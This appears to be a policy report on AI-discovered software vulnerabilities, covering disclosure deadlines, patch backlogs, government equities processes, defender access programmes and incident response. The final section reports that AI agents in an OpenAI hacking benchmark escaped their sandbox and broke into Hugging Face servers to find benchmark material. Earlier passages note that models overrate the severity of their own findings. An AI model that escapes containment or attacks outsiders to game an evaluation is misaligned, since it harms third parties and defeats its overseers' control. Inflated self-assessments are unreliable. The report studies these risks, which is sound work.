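A model's finding may be wrong, so the finder first confirms it by reproducing the problem on a separate computer. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to do much of this work, and at OpenAI a security engineer reviews every flaw that an automated system finds. When Claude found an early flaw in Firefox, one Anthropic researcher reproduced it in a virtual machine with the latest version of the browser, and two colleagues checked it again. By the time they submitted the report, Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed Firefox.

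The finder then removes duplicates by checking whether a fix already exists and whether several findings have the same cause. This is hard at scale. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of the company's published totals fell in November, mainly because many flaws it had reported duplicated its other findings.

The next step is to rate the flaw's severity, usually as low, medium, high or critical. Models tend to overrate the severity of their own findings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. A maintainer who relied on Claude's ratings would therefore treat almost twice as many flaws as urgent.

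The finder also has to locate the right maintainer and a private way to reach them. OpenAI prefers a company's security email address or GitHub's private reporting system, and avoids public bug trackers because attackers can read them. If a flaw is in a shared component, the component's maintainer has to fix it before the makers of products that use it can include the fix.

A good report saves the maintainer work. OpenAI's reports typically state what the flaw could do, which versions it affects and how to reproduce it. Anthropic includes a proposed patch where it can and labels its origin. The maintainer still has to check that the patch removes the cause of the flaw and doesn't break something else.

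The finder and maintainer then work towards a deadline. After the fix, the maintainer may publish an advisory, often with a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, so that defenders can check whether they have the affected version. The finder publishes the technical details, sometimes after the advisory.

Anthropic also publishes a hash of each finding before it reveals the details. A hash is a string of characters computed from a document. Even a small change to the document produces a different string, so outsiders can later check that Anthropic hasn't altered the finding since it computed the hash. They can't fully verify when Anthropic made the discovery, because the dates come from the company's own records.

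### The labs' deadlines

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have chosen quite different rules. The table shows Anthropic's new policy, from its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. Flaws Anthropic reports before 2027 keep the old 90-day deadline.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic, from 1 January 2027 | Google's Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | None | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | 90 days, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028 |
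| After a fix | Usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent | Usually waits 30 days before publishing full technical details | Publishes on the original date, unless the maintainer asks it to publish |
| Attackers already using the flaw | May publish without consent | 7 days, with 7 more possible | Follows a separate Google policy |
| Extra time | No fixed limit | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress and asks | Rare exceptions, for hardware |
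| No reply from the maintainer | May publish or tell others | Contacts an outside coordinator after 15 days | Publishes on the original date |

OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company set no deadline because it expected models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which could take longer to fix. This gives maintainers more time, but it puts less pressure on a company that is slow to protect its customers. OpenAI does reserve the right to publish if a maintainer hasn't acted diligently.

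Google's Project Zero used to wait longer after a fix before publishing a flaw's details. Its *90+30 policy* gives the example of a company that fixed a flaw 83 days after Google reported it, so Google published the details on day 113. Under the rule that replaced that policy in November 2026, Google would publish on day 90. From 2028 it would publish on day 30, 53 days before the company's fix.

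Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) lists Google's reasons for the deadline. Language models help attackers find the same flaws, and they can turn a patch into a working exploit so quickly that Project Zero now assumes attackers can do this instantly. Project Zero also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate over each one.

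The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* gives some evidence for the first reason. The security researcher Himanshu Anand reported a serious flaw in an online shop and learned that ten people had already reported it in the previous six weeks. In another case, a researcher and several Linux distributors agreed to keep a flaw secret for five days, but outsiders who had found the same kind of flaw published it within hours. A few striking cases can't show how often this happens, but a flaw that several honest researchers find within weeks probably won't stay hidden from attackers for 90 days.

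Companies that receive many of Project Zero's reports warned that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws. They also feared having to fix the flaws Google reported before more dangerous ones. The researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that maintainers will burn out and give up, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*. Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteer projects had taken less than 30 days to fix every bug her team reported to them in 2026, except one that took 31.

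Her figures show that volunteers can meet a short deadline when an experienced team sends them careful reports, but Anthropic's numbers suggest that volunteers often can't handle many reports at once from several labs.

### How many flaws have fixes

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. This work grew alongside Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. Early figures appear in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026).

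| Anthropic's own count, open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 (only those rated high or critical by Mythos) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (of those 1,752) | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to have a patch | 1,499 (94%) | 4,458 (88%) |

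The share without a patch fell slightly, but the number of unpatched flaws almost tripled. Anthropic said separately in May that maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws it had reported, which left 86% unpatched.

The 88% probably overstates the danger. Some maintainers fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic may miss the fix. More importantly, Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without review by an outside firm, so some may be false alarms. Outside firms reviewed the other 1,862 reports, and even if all 629 patches were for those, 66% of the reviewed reports would have no known patch.

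Outsiders have found problems with Anthropic's numbers. Garrity, who writes for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, examined the figures around the end of August. Anthropic claimed 421 patched flaws on its dashboard but listed only 202 in its detailed ledger. He also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic expected people to trust its claims without seeing the details.

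The 94% confirmation rate is also less impressive than it sounds, because Anthropic counts a finding as real if an outside firm confirms it, even when somebody has already reported the flaw or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. Garrity cites Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, where only one of the five findings Mythos reported was a confirmed vulnerability. Five findings are too few to give a general rate, but maintainers' verdicts would be a useful check on the firms'.

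Programmes in which organisations fix their own software have done better. By May, Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's business customers had used another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly in their own code. The roughly 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, but Anthropic did not say how many they had fixed in total. Mozilla has also begun fixing the 81 Firefox flaws that OpenAI found.

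These counts come from the labs or their partners, who have an interest in making the models look useful. None of them measures how many users have installed the fixes.

### How the backlog grows

Between 22 May and 2 November, a little over 23 weeks, Anthropic's count of reported flaws rose by 3,491 and its count of patched flaws by 532. That is about 149 new reports and 23 patches a week, so the backlog grew by about 126 a week. If both rates continued, the backlog after *t* weeks would be:

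4,458 + (149 − 23) × *t*

After a year, about 11,000 reported flaws would have no known patch. If Anthropic instead stopped reporting on 2 November and maintainers kept working at the same speed, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog.

The patching rate also shows little sign of improving. It was roughly 24 patches a week up to Anthropic's update in late August and 21 a week after that. Anthropic wrote in May that a high or critical flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably covers only flaws that had already been patched, so it is a poor guide to how long the others will wait.

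The calculation is rough because some reports are false and some maintainers will decide that a flaw isn't worth fixing. It also leaves out work that never reaches a maintainer. By November, people had reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't yet had the capacity to report many of the flaws it had confirmed.

Maintainers also receive vulnerability reports from many people besides Anthropic. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, describing a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic promises to try to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large number of findings.

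Slower reporting relieves maintainers but leaves flaws unfixed for longer. A lab should probably start by reporting the flaws that attackers are most likely to use, and delay the rest. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) describes Google research that supports this ordering. Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities published in the first eight months of 2026. But half of those it believed AI had found could let an attacker run commands on a computer remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Attackers used one AI-found flaw within four days of its publication.

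The backlog also makes Anthropic's new deadline hard to keep. At the rates above, at least 540 flaws a month would reach their deadline without a patch. Anthropic would have to publish them, allow many exceptions or send fewer reports. It has already been lenient. In June, VulnCheck noted that Anthropic hadn't revealed ten findings that had passed the 90-day deadline. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days for overdue flaws rated high or critical, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

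### Help for open-source maintainers

Maintainers told OpenAI that their problem was too many poor reports. Labs can help most directly by doing more of the checking themselves. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme that OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits started in June 2026, in which security engineers review findings before maintainers receive them.

The programme pays for security researchers and gives them OpenAI's models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them*, the researchers work with maintainers to confirm flaws, remove duplicates and check patches before submitting them. OpenAI reports that more than 30 projects have agreed to take part, including curl and the programming languages Python and Go. That is a small start, since Anthropic alone had reported flaws to 680 projects by November.

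Anthropic supports Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation that helps maintainers sort through bug reports. Its Claude for Open Source programme also supports maintainers and contributors. AI tools can draft patches, and Stanley sees maintainers using them for that, but somebody who knows the software still has to decide whether a patch is safe to release.

A lab could also pay maintainers for the time they spend on its reports. If each report takes a maintainer five hours (an invented figure), Anthropic's 149 reports a week would take 745 hours, or the work of about 19 full-time people. A large lab could easily afford that. Finding people who know each project well enough is harder, so the money would probably do most good if it let existing volunteers spend more time on their projects.

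### Whether a government may keep a zero-day

Labs may report a flaw to governments as well as to the software's maintainer. A cybersecurity agency can use the warning to protect hospitals or power companies before a patch exists. But an intelligence agency could use the flaw to break into a foreign government's computers, and would lose that ability once everyone had installed the fix.

The United States decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017. Agencies submit flaws they learn of that are new and not publicly known. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, provides the secretariat. Agencies with an interest in the flaw discuss it, and a board from across the government decides whether to tell the maintainer or restrict the information. The board considers how widely people use the software,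 how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do and how valuable it is for intelligence, military or police work. The charter favours disclosure in most cases, and each year the board reconsiders the flaws it has not disclosed.

Britain's Equities Process, which the intelligence agency GCHQ published in 2018, also favours disclosure by default. A panel of technical experts considers each flaw and refers difficult cases to a more senior board. The head of GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre chairs a committee that oversees the process. At least once a year, officials review decisions to keep a flaw secret. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who independently oversees surveillance, examines how the process works.

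Neither procedure gives outside maintainers a vote, and the public learns little about the results. The US government has said it disclosed 39 vulnerabilities through its process in 2023, but has not said how many it kept secret.

Supporters of keeping some flaws secret argue that intelligence agencies need them to follow terrorists, spies and hostile states, especially when targets use encryption. They add that secrecy doesn't help a rival who hasn't found the flaw. Critics point to an exploit for Microsoft Windows that the NSA kept for years. It leaked in 2017, and within weeks criminals and hostile states were using it in attacks, including WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch by then, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

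AI strengthens the critics' case by making it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw. To illustrate with invented rates, if the chance of another discovery is 1% a month, it is about 11% over a year. If the monthly chance rises to 10%, the yearly chance is about 72%, and an annual review would come too late for most flaws.

Neither the labs' public policies nor public accounts of their testing agreements with CAISI and UK AISI specify what governments may do with the flaws reported to them. OpenAI's policy lets it tell CISA and similar bodies in the US and abroad about a flaw without the maintainer's consent, but sets no conditions on how they use the information. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside coordinator but doesn't address use for intelligence purposes.

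The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers some protection while it remains in force. Federal agencies may use what companies share under it to deal with cyber threats, some serious dangers and certain crimes, but not for foreign espionage. The Act doesn't bind British agencies.

The American charter also recognises that an agreement with a private partner may restrict what the government can disclose. A lab that insists on strict confidentiality could therefore make it harder for an agency to warn the maintainer. This matters much less if the lab has already reported the flaw to the maintainer.

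A government agency that learns of a flaw could use it for attacks until a patch reaches its targets. It wouldn't have to formally decide to keep the flaw secret, because the backlog of flaws awaiting patches could give it months. A lab can reduce this risk by reporting to the maintainer first, sending the government only what defenders need, and writing into its agreements that the recipient may not use the flaw for attacks or ask for a delay. A cyber agency may sometimes need the full details urgently, so the agreement should let it request them for a stated defensive purpose.

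Such a clause would cover only flaws that the lab reports. Agencies can also use the models to find flaws themselves. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that the Pentagon has used Mythos to find and patch vulnerabilities across the US government. If the Pentagon finds a new flaw in a commercial product this way, the government decides whether to tell the maintainer under its own process rather than the lab's disclosure policy, unless the contract for the model requires disclosure.

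## Giving defenders model access and working procedures

A lab that reports a flaw helps one maintainer fix one problem. If it gives defenders access to the model, they can also look for problems the lab would never see, such as a wrong setting in a hospital's network. But the model alone may only produce a long list of suspected problems, so defenders also need a workflow that takes them from a question about a system to a repair.

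### UK AISI's search of its own cloud

UK AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, published in July 2026, describes such a workflow in detail. The institute's staff spent two weeks using AI models to attack a copy of their own research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. They were looking for misconfigurations, settings that leave a system open to attack even if the software works as designed.

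The table lists the parts of a defence workflow and what UK AISI chose for each.

| Part | What it settles | UK AISI's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What to look for, and where | Ways for an ordinary researcher to reach other people's data or steal login details |
| Model and tools | Which model to use, and the software through which it acts | Several frontier models, run through commercial coding agents or the institute's own testing software |
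| Instructions | The model's role and starting point | Review the source code, or start with a researcher's access and try to get further |
| Permissions | What the model may read, change or attack | A separate copy of the platform with no real data or users |
| Human checks | Who approves actions and confirms findings | Engineers who knew the platform; in one method, a researcher approved every action |
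| Path to a fix | Who makes the repair | The institute itself, which also runs the real platform |

The staff tried three methods. The easiest to set up was having a coding agent, a model that reads and writes software using tools, review the platform's source code. They also built an autonomous agent, gave it an ordinary researcher's access and told it to reach information that a researcher shouldn't be able to read. Finally, a security researcher directed a model step by step, following the most promising leads by hand while the model kept searching.

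Reviewing the source code produced the most reports rated high or critical, and also the most false alarms. An experienced engineer found that many of the problems were less serious than the model had rated them, or that nobody could exploit them in practice. Some were compromises the institute had made on purpose. Others had a protection elsewhere in the code that the model hadn't checked. This method was the easiest to start, but it needed the most human work because sorting the reports took so much of the best engineers' time.

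The autonomous agent and the researcher working with a model both found the same serious, previously unnoticed misconfiguration. It let an ordinary user combine five steps to reach other users' work and data, without the victims doing anything. The engineers could follow the steps once they saw them, but thought a routine review would probably have missed them. UK AISI has since fixed the problem.

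One model found this attack for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens. These figures leave out staff time, the largest cost. UK AISI doesn't report staff hours or the share of findings that were false, so readers can't work out the cost of each confirmed problem. If five people had worked full time for the two weeks at £400 a day each (an invented headcount and rate), their time would have cost £20,000, more than 20 times as much as the tokens.

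The exercise also tested the institute's alarms. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system detected some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other identities and unexpected network traffic. An organisation that repeats the exercise should therefore record what its alarms miss, because that result is useful even if the model finds no way in.

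UK AISI published its methods and lessons but not the exact steps of the attack. Other organisations can copy the procedure without those steps, which would mostly help someone attack a platform built in the same way. The procedure can also be misused, because the autonomous agent would attack any system it was pointed at. Anyone who shares such a procedure should include the limits on the agent's permissions along with the instructions.

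### Scanning the British government's code

A month earlier, UK AISI had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on a larger search. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which the NCSC runs with Britain's technology ministry, held weekly sessions where teams from nine government organisations used AI models to scan public government code. Its paper *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings in a month, for £13,000 in tokens. That is about £32 per finding, though departments already knew about some of the problems and had protected against them in other ways.

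The organisers gave the teams access to models and let them build their own tools. Three designs stood out:

- One team passed each body of code through six AI agents, each of which read and challenged the previous agent's work. In one case, an agent lowered the rating of a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. A person then checked every line before reporting anything.
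- Another team ran conventional scanning programs first. A model treated their output as leads, a second stage looked for ways to combine flaws into an attack, and a third confirmed which ones were real.
- One department turned the lessons of an audit of hundreds of services into five sets of reusable instructions, so that different people would check each service in the same way.

One of the most serious weaknesses was in the code behind an important digital service. Whenever somebody posted a certain kind of comment on a proposed change to the code, an automated process copied text from the comment into a command. A stranger could therefore write a comment that ran a program of their choice, which might have stolen the process's access keys and altered the service's code. Departments have repaired all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

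Both British projects found that the choice of model mattered less than one might expect. In the cloud exercise, every model found something worth fixing. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre concluded that many models at or near the frontier scan code about equally well when given well-defined tasks within a structured procedure. If this holds elsewhere, a good workflow may help most defenders more than access to the latest model.

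The workflow also has to include repairing the flaws. In both projects, models produced suspected problems faster than people could check them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reports that experts say models need substantial human guidance, and that according to some research, models without it can fail to fix a flaw completely or add new bugs. The NCSC has warned organisations not to rush into using AI to find vulnerabilities before considering the legal, security and staffing risks, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*.

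The code the government searched was already public and had been checked before publication, so departments could send it to an AI company with little further review. Most organisations lack this advantage. The centre plans to extend the work to private code. It will then have to decide what the AI company may keep and which of its staff may read it, because the model's findings could also be used to attack the code.

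### How the access programmes work

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, while a limited number of organisations received more permissive models. In April, OpenAI added tiers, with GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic's Project Glasswing was narrower. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to release widely and limited access to about 40 organisations.

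OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the tiers differed. OpenAI asked for a working exploit of a published flaw in React, a tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused. The trusted-access version wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but refused to run the exploit against a live internet address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, wrote a program for attacking the live address and tested it by taking control of a local server. OpenAI's example shows no step where the model checks that the user owns the target, so the protection depends on vetting users beforehand and monitoring what they do.

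In August, OpenAI reorganised this access under its Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue is meant to give most defenders general models with fewer safeguards, while Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI has trained specially for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading labs' models had often refused many defenders' requests.

Daybreak Blue solves only part of that problem. It removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model itself still refuses some requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives results from an internal test of advanced requests, such as building exploit chains or getting round a login:

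| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

These figures mainly measure whether a model will help, so they don't show that GPT-5.6-Cyber is 60 times as skilled as Sol. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol in another OpenAI test, in which models had to find flaws and write useful reports. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports sometimes being shorter and less detailed. A hospital that mainly wants to review code and check patches may therefore lose little by staying with Daybreak Blue, but a company that tests other organisations' defences will probably need Red.

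The three programmes compare as follows.

| | Trusted Access for Cyber, May 2026 | Daybreak Blue | Project Glasswing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Verified individuals and organisations that do defensive work | Approved individuals and organisations that do authorised work | About 40 organisations at first, chosen by Anthropic |
| Vetting | Identity checks, with stronger ones for the most permissive models | Identity checks and signed legal statements; hardware security keys for individuals from September 2026 | Anthropic's own selection |
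| What members gain | Fewer refusals when finding flaws, analysing malware and checking patches | No system-level cyber filters on GPT-5.6 Sol | Mythos Preview, which the public could not use |
| Monitoring | Misuse monitoring and limits on approved uses | Account monitoring and limits on approved uses | Few published details |
| What members share back | Feedback, from some partners | No general duty to share findings in OpenAI's announcement | Lessons, with each other where possible; Anthropic later let partners share findings more widely |
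| Governments | Access for all levels of the US government, and later for allies | Open to public bodies | US officials briefed; the Pentagon has used Mythos separately |

Under Trusted Access, OpenAI continued to block uses such as stealing login details, spreading malware and attacking other people's systems. These limits are useful, but the same code can serve an attacker or a defender, and a filter can't always distinguish between them. OpenAI therefore relies more on vetting users as it loosens the model's restrictions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* reports that applicants must be willing to share extensive personal information.

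These programmes are weakest in what members share back. A bank that develops a good procedure for sorting false alarms could save hundreds of others the same work, but OpenAI has published no requirement to share it. OpenAI could ask every member for a short report on what worked, how many findings were false and how long repairs took. These reports would reveal no unpatched flaws, and they would provide the information on staff time that even UK AISI's account lacks.

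### Governments as users

Governments have so far taken part in three ways, by attending briefings, using the models and helping bring them to others. OpenAI's demonstration for federal officials in April 2026 was mainly a briefing on what GPT-5.4-Cyber could do. An agency that wants to search its own systems for vulnerabilities also needs an account, trained staff and permission to use the model on government data.

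In *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan from the same month, OpenAI promised access for federal, state and local governments. It also proposed that the US government lead a centre where AI companies, cloud providers and others could exchange warnings in real time. Small hospitals, schools and water companies often can't run such models themselves, so OpenAI planned to reach them through security companies, industry bodies and programmes supported by CISA. Axios reported in *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) that OpenAI had set up partnerships with Australia, Canada and other countries by June.

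Britain had gone further in using the models. In June, Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said government staff were finding vulnerabilities that would previously have taken "weeks or months" to find (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*).

A government that joins an access programme depends on the company that runs it. OpenAI's plan allows it to reduce a user's quota, demand new identity checks, lower their tier or remove their access if the risk rises. These powers are sensible when an account is stolen, but they could interrupt a cyber agency's work in the middle of an emergency. An agreement should say who at the lab can restore access at night, and the agency should know how to continue with another model.

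### The unauthorised use of Mythos

Vetting an organisation doesn't guarantee that only its approved staff will use the model. On 21 April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Bloomberg reported that a small group of people had been using it without permission since the day of the announcement. They had got in through an outside vendor's systems, partly by using access that one of them had as a contractor's employee. According to Bloomberg's source, they wanted to try the new model and had not used it for hacking.

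Anthropic said that it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the vendor's systems. It does not appear to have published the outcome, so it isn't publicly known when the access ended or whether Anthropic would have noticed it without the report. The incident seems to have caused no serious damage, but only because the people involved chose not to cause any.

OpenAI's hardware keys would help against a thief with a stolen password, but much less against a contractor's employee who has a valid key, so a lab also has to watch for unusual use and give each vendor only the access it needs. Labs should know every company that can reach the model, including those that work for their members.

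The risk grows as labs reach customers through intermediaries. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme in which security companies such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and IBM use the models on behalf of their customers. The customers receive the findings and help with repairs, but not access to the model. This limits the number of users, but access could also leak from any of the security companies, each of which holds information about many customers' weaknesses.

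Safeguards can also stop defenders from working. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, especially long ones. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops. A false alarm could end an overnight scan of thousands of files after ten minutes, and the defender might not find out until morning.

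### Whether early access gives defenders a head start

The argument for these programmes is that defenders can find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally capable model. OpenAI's president, Brockman, makes this case in *The Defender’s Window*. He acknowledges that since OpenAI began restricting its cyber models to trusted defenders, other companies have released open-weight models only a few months behind. Anyone can download these models, run them without supervision and try to remove their refusals.

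UK AISI has measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. The best open-weight model for hacking that it had tested was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On short, narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the institute's cyber ranges, which require long attacks, it was closer to Opus 4.5 from November 2025. Open-weight models therefore trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

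The four-month end of that range is a better guide to how soon attackers will be able to find and exploit single flaws, while the seven-month end is a better guide for attacks on whole networks. If the gap stays the same, an open-weight model as good as Astra was at its release would appear between early January and early April 2027.

UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed US models on hacking. This suggests that a gap still exists, though a lower score doesn't by itself show how many months the gap will last.

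Defenders may also have less time than the gap suggests. Their access often starts after a model's release, as it did for most Daybreak users who wanted Astra's advanced cyber functions. Attackers can misuse closed models too, as one group did in 2025 when it used Claude against about 30 organisations. Attackers also don't need the best model to attack an organisation that hasn't fixed old flaws.

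Whether four to seven months is enough depends on how fast people patch. Verizon's yearly study of data breaches found in 2024 that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of their cases of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be using, once patches were available. If the same share of the remaining systems gets the patch in each later 55-day period, the share still exposed when attackers catch up is:

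0.5^((*L* − *F*) / 55)

*L* is the length of the head start in days, and *F* is how long the maintainer takes to release a patch after the head start begins. The table assumes that a defender finds and reports the flaw on the first day.

| Time until the maintainer releases a patch | Still exposed after 4 months | Still exposed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26% | 8% |
| 45 days | 38% | 12% |
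| 90 days | 67% | 21% |

If the maintainer releases a fix quickly, most systems are safe in time. If the fix takes 90 days, two-thirds of systems are still exposed after four months. The real figures are probably worse. Verizon found about 8% of cases still open after a year, whereas the formula gives 1%, because some organisations hardly patch at all. Defenders also won't find every flaw on the first day, and most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic has reported still have no known patch.

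Each patch can also help attackers find the flaw it repairs, so releasing many patches protects organisations that install them quickly but makes slower ones less safe. *The Defender's Window*, from LRQA, a consultancy that sells security services, makes a "12-18 month case" for basic security work. An organisation that spread its most urgent repairs over that period would still be working on them when open-weight models caught up.

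Early access gives defenders a much larger and more certain advantage when they can quickly fix mistakes in their own systems than when they depend on somebody else's patch. UK AISI found and fixed problems in its cloud within a two-week project, because it didn't have to wait for a maintainer or for thousands of other people to install an update. An organisation in that position could repeat the search several times in four months.

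### Who is left out

A drawback of selective access is that the lab chooses who gets the advantage. Project Glasswing's first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, which already had some of the world's best security teams. OpenAI intends to extend access to "trusted democratic allies", so a hospital in a country outside that group may have to wait. Security companies that get a model early can also sell services that their competitors can't match.

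OpenAI made a similar criticism in its action plan, arguing against confining these capabilities to a few organisations. It had a commercial reason to say so, since it was offering wider access than Anthropic. But its own early programmes also favoured large companies. The plan gives priority to those whose work protects thousands or millions of other people, and OpenAI's partners in August were mostly major security and consulting firms.

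It is reasonable to give large companies access first when a flaw is in widely used software. If Microsoft finds a flaw in Windows, its patch can protect a clinic in Kenya as well as a bank in New York, provided the clinic installs it. Giving every clinic the model would add little protection against that flaw and create many more opportunities to steal the model.

This defence doesn't work for misconfigurations. Nobody at Microsoft or Google could have patched the five-step route through UK AISI's cloud, because it depended on how the institute had set up its own system. Small organisations have misconfigurations too, and somebody has to search their networks to find them. They need either access to a model or a trusted company that will do the search at a price they can afford.

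OpenAI has begun to address this with a programme for what it calls "frontline defenders", such as local governments with small budgets and old systems. TechRepublic reports that the company has committed $1 billion to getting Daybreak to defenders. The money will help most if it also pays for people to confirm findings and make repairs.

The case for excluding some governments is stronger. An agency that can use a model to find flaws in its own network can also use it to break into others, and a lab has few ways to check what a foreign intelligence service does with the results. But countries that aren't hostile may also be left out, because they have no agreement with the lab or because their researchers can't provide the documents that an American identity check requires.

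The workflow may be the most useful thing to share with excluded defenders. UK AISI believes that almost any recent model is likely to give defenders valuable findings, so an excluded organisation could follow the institute's published method with an open-weight model on its own computers. It would miss some flaws that Astra or Mythos could find, but it would keep its code and weaknesses private, and no lab could withdraw its access.

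Labs could make selection fairer by publishing their criteria, explaining refusals and allowing appeals. They could also report how many members they have by country, size and type of organisation, so that outsiders could see whether access is spreading to hospitals and water companies or staying with the firms that had it first.

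## Notifying and investigating when a test harms an outsider

An organisation that a lab's model has attacked needs to hear from the lab quickly, because it has to lock the model out, replace stolen passwords and keys, and find out what the model took. Until it learns that the intruder was a model in a test, it may spend days looking for a human attacker.

### The order of tasks

Once a model under test or in training has touched an outside system, the lab or tester has seven tasks, in roughly this order:

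1. Stop the run, along with any related runs that could continue the attack.
2. Preserve the records before anyone cleans or rebuilds the machines.
3. Tell the victim which systems, accounts and times are involved.
4. Tell the government, including the one in the victim's country.
5. Tell other labs and testers that may have the same fault.
6. Open the records to investigators who don't work for the lab.
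7. Publish, briefly at first and later in full.

Stopping the test comes first because the model may harm another outsider within the hour. But switching a machine off erases its memory, which can destroy records of what happened. It is usually safest to disconnect the machine from the network, copy its contents, including memory, and then shut it down.

The lab should notify the victim before the government because only the victim can change its own passwords, though two people at the lab can make both calls on the same day. Other testers need to know about the fault but not the victim's name. After the summer's accidents, for instance, METR (2026) searched its own evaluations and reported on 31 August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Publication should come last because a public account could help other attackers if the victim hasn't fixed the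 vulnerability.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on the hacking benchmark ExploitGym in an environment that was supposed to have no open internet access. On 8 July, AI agents in the test reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face to look for material about the benchmark. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents used an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the others used GPT-5.6 Sol.

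Hugging Face found the attack itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company had closed the flaws, replaced the affected credentials and informed law enforcement. The company knew that AI agents had carried out the attack but not which model they used or who ran them. The Jerusalem Post, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI noticed only after the threat was contained and the FBI had been alerted.

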